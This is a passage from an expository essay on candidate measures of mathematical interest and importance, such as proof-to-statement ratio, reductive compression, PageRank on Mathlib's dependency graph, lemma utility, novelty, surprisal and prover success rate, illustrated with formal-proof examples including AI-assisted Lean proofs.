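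Even Fermat's Last Theorem, the example that makes the ratio of proof length to statement length attractive, might have an unremarkable ratio. If Fermat's equation had a solution, one could use it to build a certain elliptic curve, a kind of curve given by a cubic equation. Ken Ribet had proved that this curve could not have a property called modularity, and Wiles proved that every curve of its type has it. In a library that contains both results under their own names, the remaining proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can be quite short, and most of the length might be credited to Wiles's theorem and the lemmas behind it.

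Aksenov and colleagues mention the alternative of writing out both the proof and the statement in primitive symbols. This strongly favours Fermat's Last Theorem, because its statement uses only whole numbers, addition and powers, while its proof uses the theory of elliptic curves. However, this method counts a lemma again every time the proof uses it. It also favours elementary statements over those in advanced fields, where a single word may stand for many layers of definitions.

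One could also count each lemma once, however often the proof uses it. The line counts quoted for large formal proofs work roughly this way, except that they usually leave out anything already in Mathlib.

The ratio also depends on which version of the proof is measured. Someone writing a proof in Lean can use a tactic, a command that makes Lean construct part of the proof automatically. A calculation that takes one word in the source file may take thousands of steps in the checked proof, so its ratio can be tiny in one version and huge in the other.

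### High scores for dull theorems

Even with a fixed way to measure proof length, a short statement with a long proof can be dull. For example, there are exactly 78,498 prime numbers below one million. A straightforward proof goes through the numbers one at a time, giving a factor for each number that isn't prime and a check for each one that is. The proof has about a million entries, for a statement of about ten words. The corresponding statement for two million would have roughly twice the ratio of proof length to statement length, but nobody would learn anything more from it.

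By contrast, Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes has a short proof. Take any finite list of primes, multiply them together and add 1. The result leaves remainder 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so its prime factors are all missing from the list, and no finite list can contain every prime. This proof is only a few times as long as the statement, so the ratio ranks one of the best-known theorems in mathematics far below a table of factors.

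Gangloff gives Euclid's theorem and routine computations as counterexamples to using the ratio of proof length to statement length as a measure of interest. The ratio also conflicts with mathematicians' preferences, as Euclid's theorem suggests. They usually welcome a shorter proof of a known theorem, especially if it makes clear why the theorem is true, but a shorter proof lowers the theorem's ratio.

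The count of primes may score high only because the proof is clumsy, since there are faster ways to count primes than checking every number. But some dull theorems have unavoidably long proofs. Aksenov and colleagues describe a family of them and credit the example to the logician Sam Buss.

Take a formal system that is strong enough for arithmetic, and assume it is consistent, so that it has no proof of 0 = 1. Now choose a number k and consider this statement:

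*This system has no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than k symbols.*

The statement is true for every k. The system can also prove it, because there are only finitely many strings of fewer than k symbols, and one can check that none of them is a proof of 0 = 1. (By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the system cannot prove the version with no limit on length.)

Checking every string would prove this, but the proof would be impractically long. Much shorter proofs might exist, though Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that any proof of the statement within the system must have length at least on the order of √k, even if it introduces new definitions.

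The statement can stay short because some enormous numbers have short names. Let k be a tower of five 2s, where each 2 is the exponent of the one below. Working down from the top, 2² is 4, 2⁴ is 16 and 2¹⁶ is 65,536, so k is 2^65536. The proof then needs on the order of √k = 2^32768 symbols, a number with 9,865 digits. The statement also has to define what counts as a proof in the system, but even if that takes a million symbols, the ratio of proof length to statement length has more than 9,800 digits. Adding a sixth 2 to the tower barely lengthens the statement, and it raises the bound to order 2^(2^65535).

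Pudlák's general result is interesting because it describes how hard it is for a system to verify even a limited form of its own consistency. The individual statements differ only in the value of k, so they are not interesting, and Aksenov and colleagues call them logical curiosities.

No program will ever store a proof with 2^32768 symbols, so the example mainly shows that the ratio fails as a definition of interest. A milder version could still occur in practice. When k is a trillion, the bound is on the order of one million symbols, which a computer can easily store. A program that searched for high ratios could keep raising k to produce as many such theorems as it had room for.

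### The two lengths of the Riemann hypothesis proof

The ratio also treats proof length as if it were a fixed property of the theorem. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with help from the company's AI model, Claude. He released the proof as roughly 17 million lines of Lean, and the non-profit that develops Lean said the next day that it had full confidence in the proof, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

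Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two shorter versions, also written with Claude. One is meant to be readable, and the other to use as little code as possible. The news article *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that both prove the same results as the original, and that the mathematician Michael Rubinstein found no errors when he checked the compact version. The figures below come from ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*.

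| Version | Lines of code | All lines | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, November 20 | about 15 million | 17.4 million | 175,188 |
| Readable, November 25 | about 300,000 | 477,000 | 801 |
| Compact, November 25 | about 76,000 | 113,000 | 792 |

Going from 17 million lines to 76,000 is a reduction by a factor of about 220. This slightly exaggerates the change, because the 76,000 excludes comments and blank lines. Counting all lines in both versions gives a factor of about 150. Using Sernau's figure of 15 million instead of 17 million gives about 200.

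The statement did not get shorter in those five days. Mathlib already had a formal version, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* as part of their work on the zeta function. If one measures the proof by the length of its code, the ratio for the Riemann hypothesis therefore fell by a factor of at least 150 in less than a week. The denominator also depends on how one counts, because Mathlib gives the whole statement a one-word name. A program could count that name as one token or count the few dozen tokens in its definition.

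It would have been hard to tell in advance how much of the original was avoidable. ITHome describes a volunteer project that tried to delete everything the final theorem did not depend on. It could remove only about 8 percent of the code, and the trimmed version never compiled. Later code relied on almost all the lines, yet more than 99 percent of them turned out to be unnecessary. A dependency graph can reveal unused lemmas, but it can't show that a whole branch of the proof is longer than it needs to be.

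Sernau said that part of his method was to expand the definitions into one long, flat proof, look for simplifications that cut across the original files, and then pack the result up again. Some parts needed completely new arguments, including one that removed material related to a separate problem, Vandiver's conjecture. The original length therefore reflected both how Claude had organised the proof and which mathematical route it had taken. Alpöge also acknowledged that his code contained many unnecessary developments.

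The compact version may not be close to the minimum length either. ITHome quotes an online commenter who had been working on a separate version with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and claimed to have finished about 70 percent of the proof in 35,000 lines. At that rate, the whole proof would take about 50,000 lines.

The Riemann hypothesis still has an extremely long proof for its statement, at 76,000 lines, and its ratio would rank near the top of most libraries. The problem is more serious for ordinary theorems. A typical Mathlib entry has about a hundred tokens, so tidying a proof by a few dozen tokens could move a theorem past many others in the ranking.

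Machine-written proofs seem especially likely to be longer than necessary. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared 96 projects from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics with Mathlib, using the full proofs that Lean checks. In OpenAI's collection, 40 percent of the proofs would be smaller without their intermediate claims, compared with 13 percent in Mathlib.

Aryal also calculated how much shorter each collection could be if it proved every repeated piece once and then reused it. OpenAI's proofs achieve 31 percent of the possible saving, compared with 73 percent in Mathlib. Tactics explain only a small part of this gap, since the figures are 55 and 86 percent for proofs that use no automation. A ranking that mixed the two collections would probably give machine-written proofs an advantage unrelated to the theorems.

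### Would the shortest proof be a better measure?

A natural fix is to use the length of the shortest possible proof, not of the proof someone found. The Riemann hypothesis would then have had the same score on November 20 and November 25, and a program could not raise a theorem's score by padding its proof.

The definition would have to specify the formal system and which earlier results a proof may cite, because the length of the shortest proof depends on both. Once a library contains the Riemann hypothesis as a theorem, the shortest proof of it is a citation. Aksenov and colleagues point out that two versions of a theory can prove the same theorems but differ enormously in how long the proofs are. In some cases, no computable function of a theorem's proof length in one version bounds its proof length in the other.

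Once those choices are made and one proof is known, a program could in principle find the shortest proof by listing every text shorter than the known proof and running the checker on each one. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10¹⁷⁰ texts of length 100, and most proofs are much longer. A better search can skip many of these texts, but a method that always found the shortest proof in time bounded by a fixed power of that proof's length would show that P = NP, which means roughly that any problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most computer scientists believe this is false.

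In practice, people can only try to shorten a known proof. Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026), in *ProofOptimizer*, trained a language model to do this because the proofs that AI systems find are often too long for people to understand. Running such a tool on every proof before computing the ratio would probably remove some of the worst padding. But the result would only be an upper limit on the length of the shortest proof, and it would depend on how much effort had gone into shortening. The Riemann hypothesis had a team at Anthropic and a crowd of volunteers trying to shorten its proof within days, while an obscure theorem might get one pass from an automatic tool. The measure could therefore give a theorem a lower score just because more people had worked on shortening its proof.

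Showing that a proof is nearly as short as possible requires a lower bound like Pudlák's. Logicians have such bounds mainly for statements they constructed for the purpose, and hardly ever for the theorems that other mathematicians work on. Buss's example would keep its enormous score under the new definition, since Pudlák's bound applies to the shortest proof too. Euclid's theorem would still score near the bottom, because its shortest proof can't be longer than the few lines we already have.

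## Is a result valuable because it shortens other mathematics?

The proof/statement ratio depends only on a theorem and its own proof. One can also judge a theorem by how much it shortens the rest of mathematics. Suppose the same 40-token argument appears in ten proofs in a library, where it takes up 400 tokens. Turning it into a lemma takes 8 tokens for the statement, 40 for the proof, and 3 for the citation in each of the ten proofs, or 78 in all, which saves 322 tokens.

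If n proofs use the lemma, it saves 37n − 48 tokens, so it adds length when only one proof uses it and reduces length when two or more do. Theorems with short proofs can also save many tokens. If a 10-token argument recurs in 1,000 proofs, a lemma with a statement and citations of the same length as before saves 6,982 tokens, although its proof is barely longer than its statement.

Barkeshli and colleagues give a general version of this calculation, which they take from research on programs that write other programs. They define the utility of an abstraction, meaning a lemma, function or definition that gets its own name:

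utility = (cost of the library before) − (cost of the abstraction) − (cost of the library rewritten to use it)

In the example this is 400 − 48 − 30 = 322, leaving out the parts of the library that stay the same.

A program that writes its own library can raise the utility by padding the library with repetitive proofs, without finding a better lemma. Suppose it writes 20 near-identical proofs containing the 40-token argument before it extracts the lemma. The argument then takes up 800 tokens, and the lemma and its citations take up 108, so the saving is 692 tokens.

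### Bringing other theorems within reach

One way to prevent this is to judge a theorem by how much it helps with all provable statements, including those nobody has written down. *Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts Towards an AI Mathematician* (Bengio and Whitammer, 2024; cited by Gangloff as Bengio and Malkin) proposes such a measure. A good library is short, and many provable statements lie within a small number of steps, k, of something in it. A new theorem is useful if adding it improves the library in this sense.

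For example, proving that 3,000 + 2 = 2 + 3,000 from the two rules that define addition takes about 3,000 steps, because the rules reduce the second number by one at a time, and on the right-hand side that number is 3,000. Once the library contains n + m = m + n, proving this fact or any other of the same form takes one step. By contrast, adding the result of one large multiplication to the library shortens very few other proofs.

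Requiring the library to be short rules out some easy tricks. Joining a hundred theorems with "and" produces a single theorem about as long as the hundred combined. An awkward variant of a known theorem makes the library longer without shortening other proofs.

Deciding how to count the statements within reach is harder, because substituting numbers into n + m = m + n already gives infinitely many. Barkeshli and colleagues face the same difficulty when they consider counting a theorem's connections to everything provable. They would need to give long or deep statements less weight, and they doubt that this would differ much from ignoring statements beyond some size. Weighting the remaining statements equally would not help, because most short provable statements are trivial, like n + 0 + 0 = n, and a library that compressed them well would mainly be good at producing trivia. Choosing better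 weights requires deciding which statements matter, which is what the measure was supposed to determine.

Bengio and Whitammer acknowledge that their objective would take too much computation to evaluate and suggest substitutes. One is to look at how, and how often, other proofs use a theorem. Another is to train a program on the library and test how well it guesses whether other statements are provable before trying to prove them. They suggest testing on a held-out part of Mathlib, but Mathlib contains what people thought worth adding, so the result would partly reflect the contributors' taste.

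### Compression through nested definitions

Aksenov and colleagues propose that the mathematics people already have differs from everything else one could prove because it compresses well when definitions build on earlier definitions. They compare this to writing numbers. Without names for larger units, writing a million takes a million strokes. If we define ten as ten ones, a hundred as ten tens and a thousand as ten hundreds, every definition is equally short, yet each unit is ten times as large as the one before.

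They looked for the same pattern in Mathlib. For each entry they computed its depth and its expanded length. Depth is the length of the longest chain of references from the entry down to Lean's most basic concepts. Expanded length is the number of basic symbols left after replacing every name with what it stands for. If an entry refers twice to a lemma with an expanded length of 500 and three times to basic concepts, its expanded length is 2 × 500 + 3 = 1,003.

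The median expanded length roughly doubles with each level of depth, while the written length stays about the same. The deepest entries are at about level 300. The longest expansion belongs to a theorem in algebraic geometry and has about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. Barkeshli and colleagues put its written proof at about 600 lines. Most of the expansion is repeated copies of the same lemmas. A version that wrote out each lemma once could not be longer than Mathlib and Lean's core library together.

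Aksenov and colleagues turn the comparison into a score called reductive compression, written T₀, with the T standing for taste:

T₀ = (expanded length of the statement and proof) / (written length of the statement and proof)

Unlike the proof/statement ratio, T₀ can give a high score to a definition. They suggest that an AI agent could track the average T₀ of the results around it to stay close to the kind of mathematics people do.

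Aksenov and colleagues also built simple mathematical models of when a few names can shorten a lot of text. If only the number of symbols matters and not their order, a few names are enough. For example, with names for the powers of ten, one can write any number below a million with at most 54 symbols, nine for each of six digits. If order matters, as it does in a string of letters, there are far more strings than short combinations of names. They proved that in this case, when the number of named strings of each length grows no faster than a fixed power of that length, some strings always shrink by at most a constant factor. Measurements of Mathlib fit the first model much better, even though order matters in a formal proof. Aksenov and colleagues conclude that human mathematics is a thin, unusually compressible part of formal mathematics.

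This is good evidence that Mathlib compresses well, but dull mathematics can compress just as well. Let P₀ be the statement n + 0 = n, let P₁ be "P₀ and P₀", let P₂ be "P₁ and P₁", and so on. Each definition takes a few tokens, and the expanded length doubles at every level, much as in Mathlib. After 300 levels it exceeds 10⁹⁰ symbols, so T₀ is enormous even though the statement only repeats n + 0 = n.

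T₀ also measures how much an entry benefits from the library, rather than how much the library benefits from the entry. One Mathlib theorem states that zero is infinitesimal in the hyperreals, a number system that contains infinitely small numbers. The theorem takes 8 tokens to write and has an expanded length of 3.6 × 10³¹, so its T₀ is about 4.5 × 10³⁰. It is a trivial special case, and its score is high because the construction of the hyperreals is elaborate. Aksenov and colleagues recognise that entries like this contribute little compression of their own, and warn that following T₀ could push an agent towards abstraction for its own sake. Anything stated about a sufficiently abstract object gets a high score, while theorems about whole numbers, which are closer to the bottom of the library, tend to score much lower.

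### Can importance be independent of human taste?

A program could compute all of these measures without a mathematician's input, and Barkeshli and colleagues think this is worth attempting. They accept that biology, social life and the physical world have shaped what people find interesting, but these influences change over time and may take a while to pass on to a program. Compression has a precise definition, so a program can measure it even in areas of mathematics that nobody has explored. They also point out that some huge, complicated-looking mathematical objects have turned out to have simple features, and they hope the network of all provable statements will too.

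They suggest their own measure of importance, efficiency, which is roughly the proof/statement ratio with the simplest possible proof in place of the known one. They credit earlier work with the idea that an important theorem shortens the proofs of other theorems, and suggest that such a theorem would appear in the network as a hub with many connections. Other theorems might be important as bottlenecks that link two fields, as in the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

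A measure that leaves out taste can still depend on human choices. People choose the axioms and rules, which affect how long proofs are. Barkeshli and colleagues acknowledge that a theorem might be a hub in the mathematics people have written but unremarkable among all provable statements. The lemma that saved 322 tokens is important only relative to written mathematics, because its score depends on ten proofs that somebody happened to write.

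They mention several kinds of importance that the structure of proofs might miss. A conjecture can become important partly because it has resisted attempts for centuries, and much of mathematics owes its importance to science. If no structural measure picks out human mathematics, they think mathematics may be more like art or engineering, and that a program would have to understand people before it could do mathematics that people care about.

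### Counting uses

The simplest way to estimate how much a theorem helps other proofs is to count how many of them use it. In *The Network Structure of Mathlib*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this for 308,129 entries with 8.4 million links between them. The most-used entry, with 89,936 uses, is a device that lets Lean read a numeral such as 2 as a member of whichever number system the context requires. The next, with 69,580, is the fact that everything equals itself. The Chinese Remainder Theorem, a famous result about finding a number with given remainders, is not in the top 100.

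One reason is that Lean adds 74.2 percent of the links automatically. A mathematician who writes a + 0 = a cites nothing, but Lean records references to addition, the numeral 0, and the rules that connect them with the number system in use. The count therefore depends heavily on how Lean works. Li and colleagues suggest that the links visible in the source code are closer to what its writers had in mind.

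Removing the automatic links would probably not solve the whole problem, because basic facts are useful. The most-used theorem in the library is that if a = b and b = c, then a = c. Mathematicians rely on it constantly, on paper as well as in Lean, but have no reason to think about it.

Usage counts seem to work better for concepts. Among the entries that introduce a new type of object, the most used include categories (44,487 uses), the real numbers (26,637) and topological spaces (25,310), all central to modern mathematics.

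At the other end of the ranking, 44.8 percent of the theorems have no uses in other entries, and the median theorem has one use. Many of the unused theorems are automatic copies. When someone proves a result about multiplication, Lean can generate the corresponding result about addition, whether or not anyone needs it. In one group of entries about addition, 92.2 percent of the theorems have no uses.

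A theorem can also have no uses because it ends a line of work. Dirichlet's theorem says that a sequence that goes up by the same amount each time, such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …, contains infinitely many primes if its first term and step have no common factor. The theorem's Mathlib file ends the longest chain of imports that Li and colleagues found, and no other Mathlib file imports it. A count of uses in other files would therefore give this celebrated theorem a zero, the same as an unwanted copy.

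### A score that weighs each use

PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, gives a link more weight if it comes from an important page. Aksenov and colleagues propose a version for mathematics in which a walker moves at random through the dependency graph. At each step, with probability α, the walker follows a reference from the current entry to something it uses. Otherwise, the walker jumps to an entry anywhere in the library, with higher compression scores making an entry more likely to be chosen. An entry's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run.

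The probability of moving from entry u to entry v is:

P(v, u) = α × w(u, v)/W(u) + (1 − α) × J₀(v)/Z

Here w(u, v) is the number of times u refers to v, and W(u) is the total number of references u makes. J₀ is a weighted average of reductive compression and the proof/statement ratio, after both are rescaled to be comparable. Z is the sum of J₀ over all entries. If an entry has no references to follow, the usual solution is to always jump from it.

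Consider a library with a basic fact D, a lemma L and two theorems A and B:

| Entry | What it refers to | J₀ | References from others | Score with α = 0.5 | Score with α = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | nothing | 1 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| L | D ten times | 2 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| A | L three times, D once | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| B | L once | 3 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Suppose α is 0.5. All moves from D are jumps, as are half the moves from the other entries, so jumps make up 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625 of all moves. L has 2/10 of the total J₀, so jumps contribute 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.125 to its score. A has a score of 0.25 and three quarters of its references are to L, so it contributes 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.094. B has a score of 0.1875 and refers only to L, so it contributes 0.5 × 0.1875, or about 0.094. L's score is therefore about 0.31.

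L ranks first when α is 0.5, even though D is referenced 11 times and L only 4 times. This is because ten of the references to D come from L, and PageRank divides by the number of references an entry makes, so repeating a reference ten times has no more effect here than making it once. The theorems also get credit for their own compression, even though nothing refers to them.

However, the order depends on α. When α is 0.85, a common choice for web pages, D returns to first place. References always lead down towards the basic facts, so fewer jumps mean more time spent there. Aksenov and colleagues expect α to need careful tuning, since the score could otherwise concentrate on the axioms or on the entries with the highest J₀.

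Li and colleagues ran ordinary PageRank on Mathlib with α = 0.85. This moved the constructor for categories, the operation that assembles a category from its parts, from outside the top 20 by raw count to first place. They attribute this to the 59,724 entries on category theory that depend on it, directly or indirectly. But the rest of the top ten is mostly devices for handling numerals, inequalities and other basic structures, and the fact that everything equals itself still ranks sixth. Biasing PageRank's random jumps towards entries with high J₀ might improve the ranking, but it would also introduce the weaknesses of the two measures on which J₀ is based.

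### Growing a library from three axioms

Counts of past uses are no help to a program that starts without a library. Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, studied this situation in propositional logic, which deals with how statements combine through words such as "not" and "if". They used a Hilbert system, a minimal kind of formal system named after the mathematician David Hilbert. Theirs has three axioms, in which → means "implies" and ¬ means "not":

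- A → (B → A)
- (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
- (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A)

Its only rule is that from X and X → Y one may conclude Y.

Their program tries to prove a formula by choosing up to seven moves, each of which introduces an axiom or applies the rule. If it proves a different formula along the way, it keeps that formula as a theorem and a future goal. A neural network learns from the successful proofs. After each generation of 204,800 attempts, the program selects theorems to reuse as lemmas.

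It judges their usefulness in two stages. It first removes any theorem that is a special case of another. For example, (A → B) → (A → B) is a special case of A → A. It then ranks the rest by how likely it is to be able to prove them again, which it estimates as follows:

reprovability = (successful attempts + 1) / (attempts + 2)

Theorems with the lowest values come first. A theorem that the program has failed to re-prove in eight attempts gets 1/10, while one with a single failed attempt gets 1/3. The added constants keep a few failures from counting too heavily.

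Over six generations, the program added 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0 theorems to its library, for a total of 38. The number of theorems it had discovered kept growing and reached tens of thousands, so the shrinking additions do not mean it was running out of theorems. Using a library theorem takes one move, however long its own proof is, so each addition can bring new theorems within the seven-move limit. This is in effect a small version of Bengio and Whitammer's idea of bringing more statements within k steps.

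Ota and colleagues tested the results on 30 problems derived from a logic textbook. The program had proved nine of them (30 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, solved about 23 percent without the library of 38 theorems. With the theorems in the prompt, success rates rose for GPT-4o and for GPT-5 at every reasoning setting.

One of the problems that GPT-5 solved only with the library was A → (¬A → B), which says that anything follows from a contradiction. Its proof used two theorems from the library:

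- Theorem 1: ¬A → (A → B)
- Theorem 2: (A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C)))

Theorem 1 is the goal with its two assumptions in the other order. Theorem 2 helps to swap them, although it looks pointless because it is the second axiom with an unused assumption D inserted. Substituting ¬A, A and B for A, B and C in Theorem 2, and applying the result to Theorem 1, gives D → ((¬A → A) → (¬A → B)) for any D. When D is A, the second axiom turns this into (A → (¬A → A)) → (A → (¬A → B)). The part before the main arrow is an instance of the first axiom, so the goal follows.

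This is better evidence of usefulness than the program's own score, because the theorems helped models that had played no part in choosing them. But the test is small, with each problem counting for more than three percentage points and each model getting one attempt per problem. Comparing results with and without the library also can't show that low reprovability is a good way to choose lemmas, since another set of 38 theorems might have helped as much. Theorem 2 shows that a useful theorem can be uninteresting, since it saves work in this system but a logician free to swap assumptions would never need to state it.

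### How the savings depend on the library

The same lemma can save a lot of text in one library and none in another. If the library in the earlier example has a tactic that constructs the whole 40-token argument from a 2-token command, the ten proofs use only 20 tokens for it. The lemma would take 8 tokens for its statement, 2 for its proof and 30 for citations, so adding it would make the library 20 tokens longer. But the full proofs that Lean checks still contain the argument ten times, so the lemma could save 322 tokens if we measure their length instead.

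For Mathlib, Aksenov and colleagues measured written length in tokens of source code, because counting Lean's internal references would have made proofs that use tactics look long even when the automation had only used basic facts. This choice is sensible, but someone who writes a better tactic can change the apparent value of many lemmas without changing any of the mathematics.

A shorter library may also be harder to work with. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that every new name gives a prover another option at each step. Suppose a prover has 100 results to choose from and the proof takes six steps. There are then 100⁶, or a trillion, possible sequences. A lemma that shortens the proof to four steps reduces this to about 100 million. But if the library gains 900 lemmas that don't help with this proof, the number rises to 1,000⁶, a million times the original number, even if those lemmas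 save a great deal of text elsewhere. Real provers narrow the options in advance, which makes the search smaller but may exclude the lemma the proof requires.

A score computed on an existing library takes its definitions as given, but an agent exploring new mathematics has to invent its own. Barkeshli and colleagues tentatively estimate that finding an abstraction of size c in a library of size N takes time proportional to N × bᶜ, where b is the effective number of options at each step of building it. Even if b is only 1.5, bᶜ is about 11 million for an abstraction of 40 tokens and about 120 trillion for one of 80. Building large abstractions in layers greatly reduces the search time, because each layer can be small. The best set of definitions may still be too hard to find, since a definition that looks useless on its own may be needed to build a later one.

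### Theorems that may resist compression

If people find mathematics interesting because it compresses, there should be plenty of mathematics that does not compress. Aksenov and colleagues look for it among Boolean formulas, which combine true-or-false variables using "and", "or" and "not". A formula is unsatisfiable if no assignment of values to its variables makes it true. Checking every assignment always proves this, but 100 variables have about 10³⁰ assignments. They argue that for typical unsatisfiable formulas the shortest proofs are exponentially long and essentially amount to this check, so no system of definitions could shorten them much. They therefore place such theorems outside human mathematics.

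In 3-SAT, the standard version of the problem, the formula is a list of conditions with three variables each. Computer scientists have known for decades of algorithms that are faster than checking every assignment, but these still take exponential time. One of the best needs about 1.33ⁿ steps for n variables. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. Anthropic's own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), gives a subexponential-time algorithm, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than the number of variables. When the algorithm finds that a formula is unsatisfiable, a record of its steps, together with a proof that the algorithm is correct, proves that no assignment works.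 For large formulas, this proof is far shorter than checking every assignment. For example, if the exponent were n/log₂ n, a formula with 1,000 variables would need about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with roughly 2⁴¹⁰ for the 1.33ⁿ algorithm and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ for checking every assignment.

Even a proof with 2¹⁰⁰ steps would be far too long to write down, so these theorems may still resist compression in practice. Nobody knows whether every unsatisfiable formula has a proof of polynomial length, meaning one bounded by a fixed power of the formula's length. Aksenov and colleagues say that compressing such proofs radically would contradict the assumption that P ≠ NP, but this follows only if one could also find the short proofs quickly, and they might exist but be very hard to find. According to Barkeshli and colleagues, it is also an open problem whether definitions can ever shorten proofs in propositional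 logic by more than a polynomial amount.

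## Do novelty, surprise and difficulty pick out interesting statements?

A program can score a statement for novelty by checking whether it is already known, for surprise by measuring how well a language model could have predicted it, and for difficulty by measuring how often a prover succeeds in proving it. It can compute these scores for unproved conjectures, whereas proof length and later use are no help in choosing among them.

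### Novelty and surprise

The simplest novelty score is 1 if a statement is missing from a library and 0 if it is there. Comparing only the text would count b + a = a + b as new even if the library already has n + m = m + n. *LeanConjecturer* (Onda, Kasaura and colleagues, 2025) instead uses Lean's "exact?" command, which looks for an existing theorem that immediately proves the statement. If the command finds none, the statement counts as new.

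Other scores measure how far a new statement is from its nearest neighbour in the library. To do this, a program can turn each statement into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar statements get similar lists. But someone has to decide what makes two statements similar. HR's novelty score counted repeated groupings of examples instead of measuring distance. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, point out that when there are more possible objects than anyone could ever encounter, a count-based novelty score depends completely on how one groups or smooths them.

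The usual measure of surprise is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model assigns to a text. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, so a symbol with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. The surprisal of a statement is the sum of its symbols' surprisals, with each symbol predicted from the ones before it.

Novelty and surprisal can both be high for a dull statement:

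48,271 × 9,137 = 441,052,127

Probably nobody has written this equation down before. A model that can't multiply might assign each digit of the answer a probability of 1/10. The nine digits then carry 9 × log₂ 10, or about 30 bits, as much as a run of thirty heads from a fair coin. Multiplying longer numbers gives more bits. The false equation that ends in 8 would get exactly the same surprise score from this model.

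Requiring a statement to score well on both measures doesn't help, because most arbitrary facts score well on both. There are far more of them than people could ever record, and they are hard to predict.

When mathematicians call a theorem surprising, they usually mean that they expected something else. For example, a standard estimate of the number of primes below a given number is too high in every case anyone has computed, but J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low infinitely often. A model that guesses the digits of a product has no such expectation. Surprisal can't separate these two cases because it depends only on the probability the model gave to what appeared, not on whether the model had confidently predicted something else. Whether the theorems people single out have high or low surprisal is an empirical question.

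### Rewarding what a learner can learn

The same problem occurs in research on artificial curiosity, where a program gets a reward for observations it failed to predict. Such a program can get stuck watching a television that shows only static, since static is always unpredictable and there is nothing to learn from it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's answer was to reward compression progress, which is how much better the learner can compress its data after learning something:

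progress = (bits for the model and the data before learning) − (bits for the model and the data after learning)

Suppose a learner has stored the answers to 1,000 multiplications like the one above, which take up about 30,000 bits. If it then discovers a 500-bit program for multiplying, it can delete the answers and calculate them when needed, which saves about 29,500 bits. The learner is rewarded for this saving, and so for finding the rule. One more product now brings no progress, because the learner can already calculate it. It also brings no progress to a learner that can't learn multiplication, which just has another 30 bits to store.

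Compression progress resembles the utility of an abstraction, discussed in the previous section, but it depends on the particular learner and disappears once that learner has learned the idea. A learner that writes its own data can inflate either score. It can inflate compression progress by producing 1,000 statements from an arbitrary rule and then finding the rule.

A more practical difficulty is that learning progress can be measured only after the learning is done. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore define interestingness as expected future progress, and ask when it can be predicted from past progress. For a string of 0s and 1s, they consider the shortest program that outputs the string within a given limit on computing time. Raising the limit can shorten this program but never lengthen it, and each nontrivial reduction is a discovery of some structure in the string.

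They prove that the chance of a further discovery falls exponentially with the gap since the last one. Ignoring a factor that depends on the length of the string, each extra unit in the gap halves the chance, so a further discovery is about a thousand times less likely after a gap of 20 units than after a gap of 10. The number and size of the earlier discoveries hardly affect this chance.

The result depends on where the strings come from. It holds if one picks the bits of a string at random, and also if one picks a program at random and runs it, although expected progress is considerably greater in the second case. If one also assumes that long-running programs are unlikely, one can expect almost no further progress.

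The theorem's time scale is also extreme. One unit of the gap corresponds to adding one bit to a program and allowing the longest time that any halting program of that length can run. This maximum grows faster with program length than any computable function. Herrmann and Schmidhuber tested the pattern at realistic times by running about 2.5 billion short programs in three simple computing systems, for up to 100,000 steps each, and found that recent progress again predicted further progress.

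This gives some support to the rule that effort should stay with topics that have recently become simpler. It is weak evidence about mathematics, where a problem can go untouched for decades until someone brings in a tool from another field. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect the whole history of progress to matter more in structured domains than for their random strings.

### New statements that a standard tactic can't prove

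A cheaper way to remove arbitrary facts is to discard anything that a standard tactic can prove. LeanConjecturer combines this with a novelty check. It gives OpenAI's model o3 a file from Mathlib and asks for as many slight variations on its theorems as possible. The valid new statements then become the input for another round, up to a maximum of 15 rounds. Onda and colleagues started from 40 files:

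| Stage | Conjectures left |
|---|---|
| Generated by o3 | 12,289 |
| Lean can read the statement | 10,950 |
| "exact?" finds no theorem that proves it | 4,130 |
| The tactic aesop can't prove it | 3,776 |

The novelty check removes 62 percent of the readable conjectures, partly because it also compares them with the program's own earlier output. Aesop then removes only 9 percent of what remains. It would probably remove the multiplication above, since Lean can calculate the answer, but an equally arbitrary statement whose proof takes a little more than calculation would get through.

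False statements also pass both checks, because they have no proof for either check to find. Onda and colleagues acknowledge this and use a separate prover to establish which conjectures are true.

Novel statements are also easy to produce. For 25 of the 40 files, the program was still finding new conjectures when it reached the limit on rounds. One file contained a single theorem, from which the program generated 412 conjectures, and 108 of them passed every check. These are all variations on one theorem, so they probably don't all deserve a mathematician's attention.

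### Statements just within a prover's reach

Passing or failing one tactic is a crude measure of difficulty. A finer one is the share of a prover's attempts that succeed:

success rate = (attempts that give a correct proof) / (all attempts)

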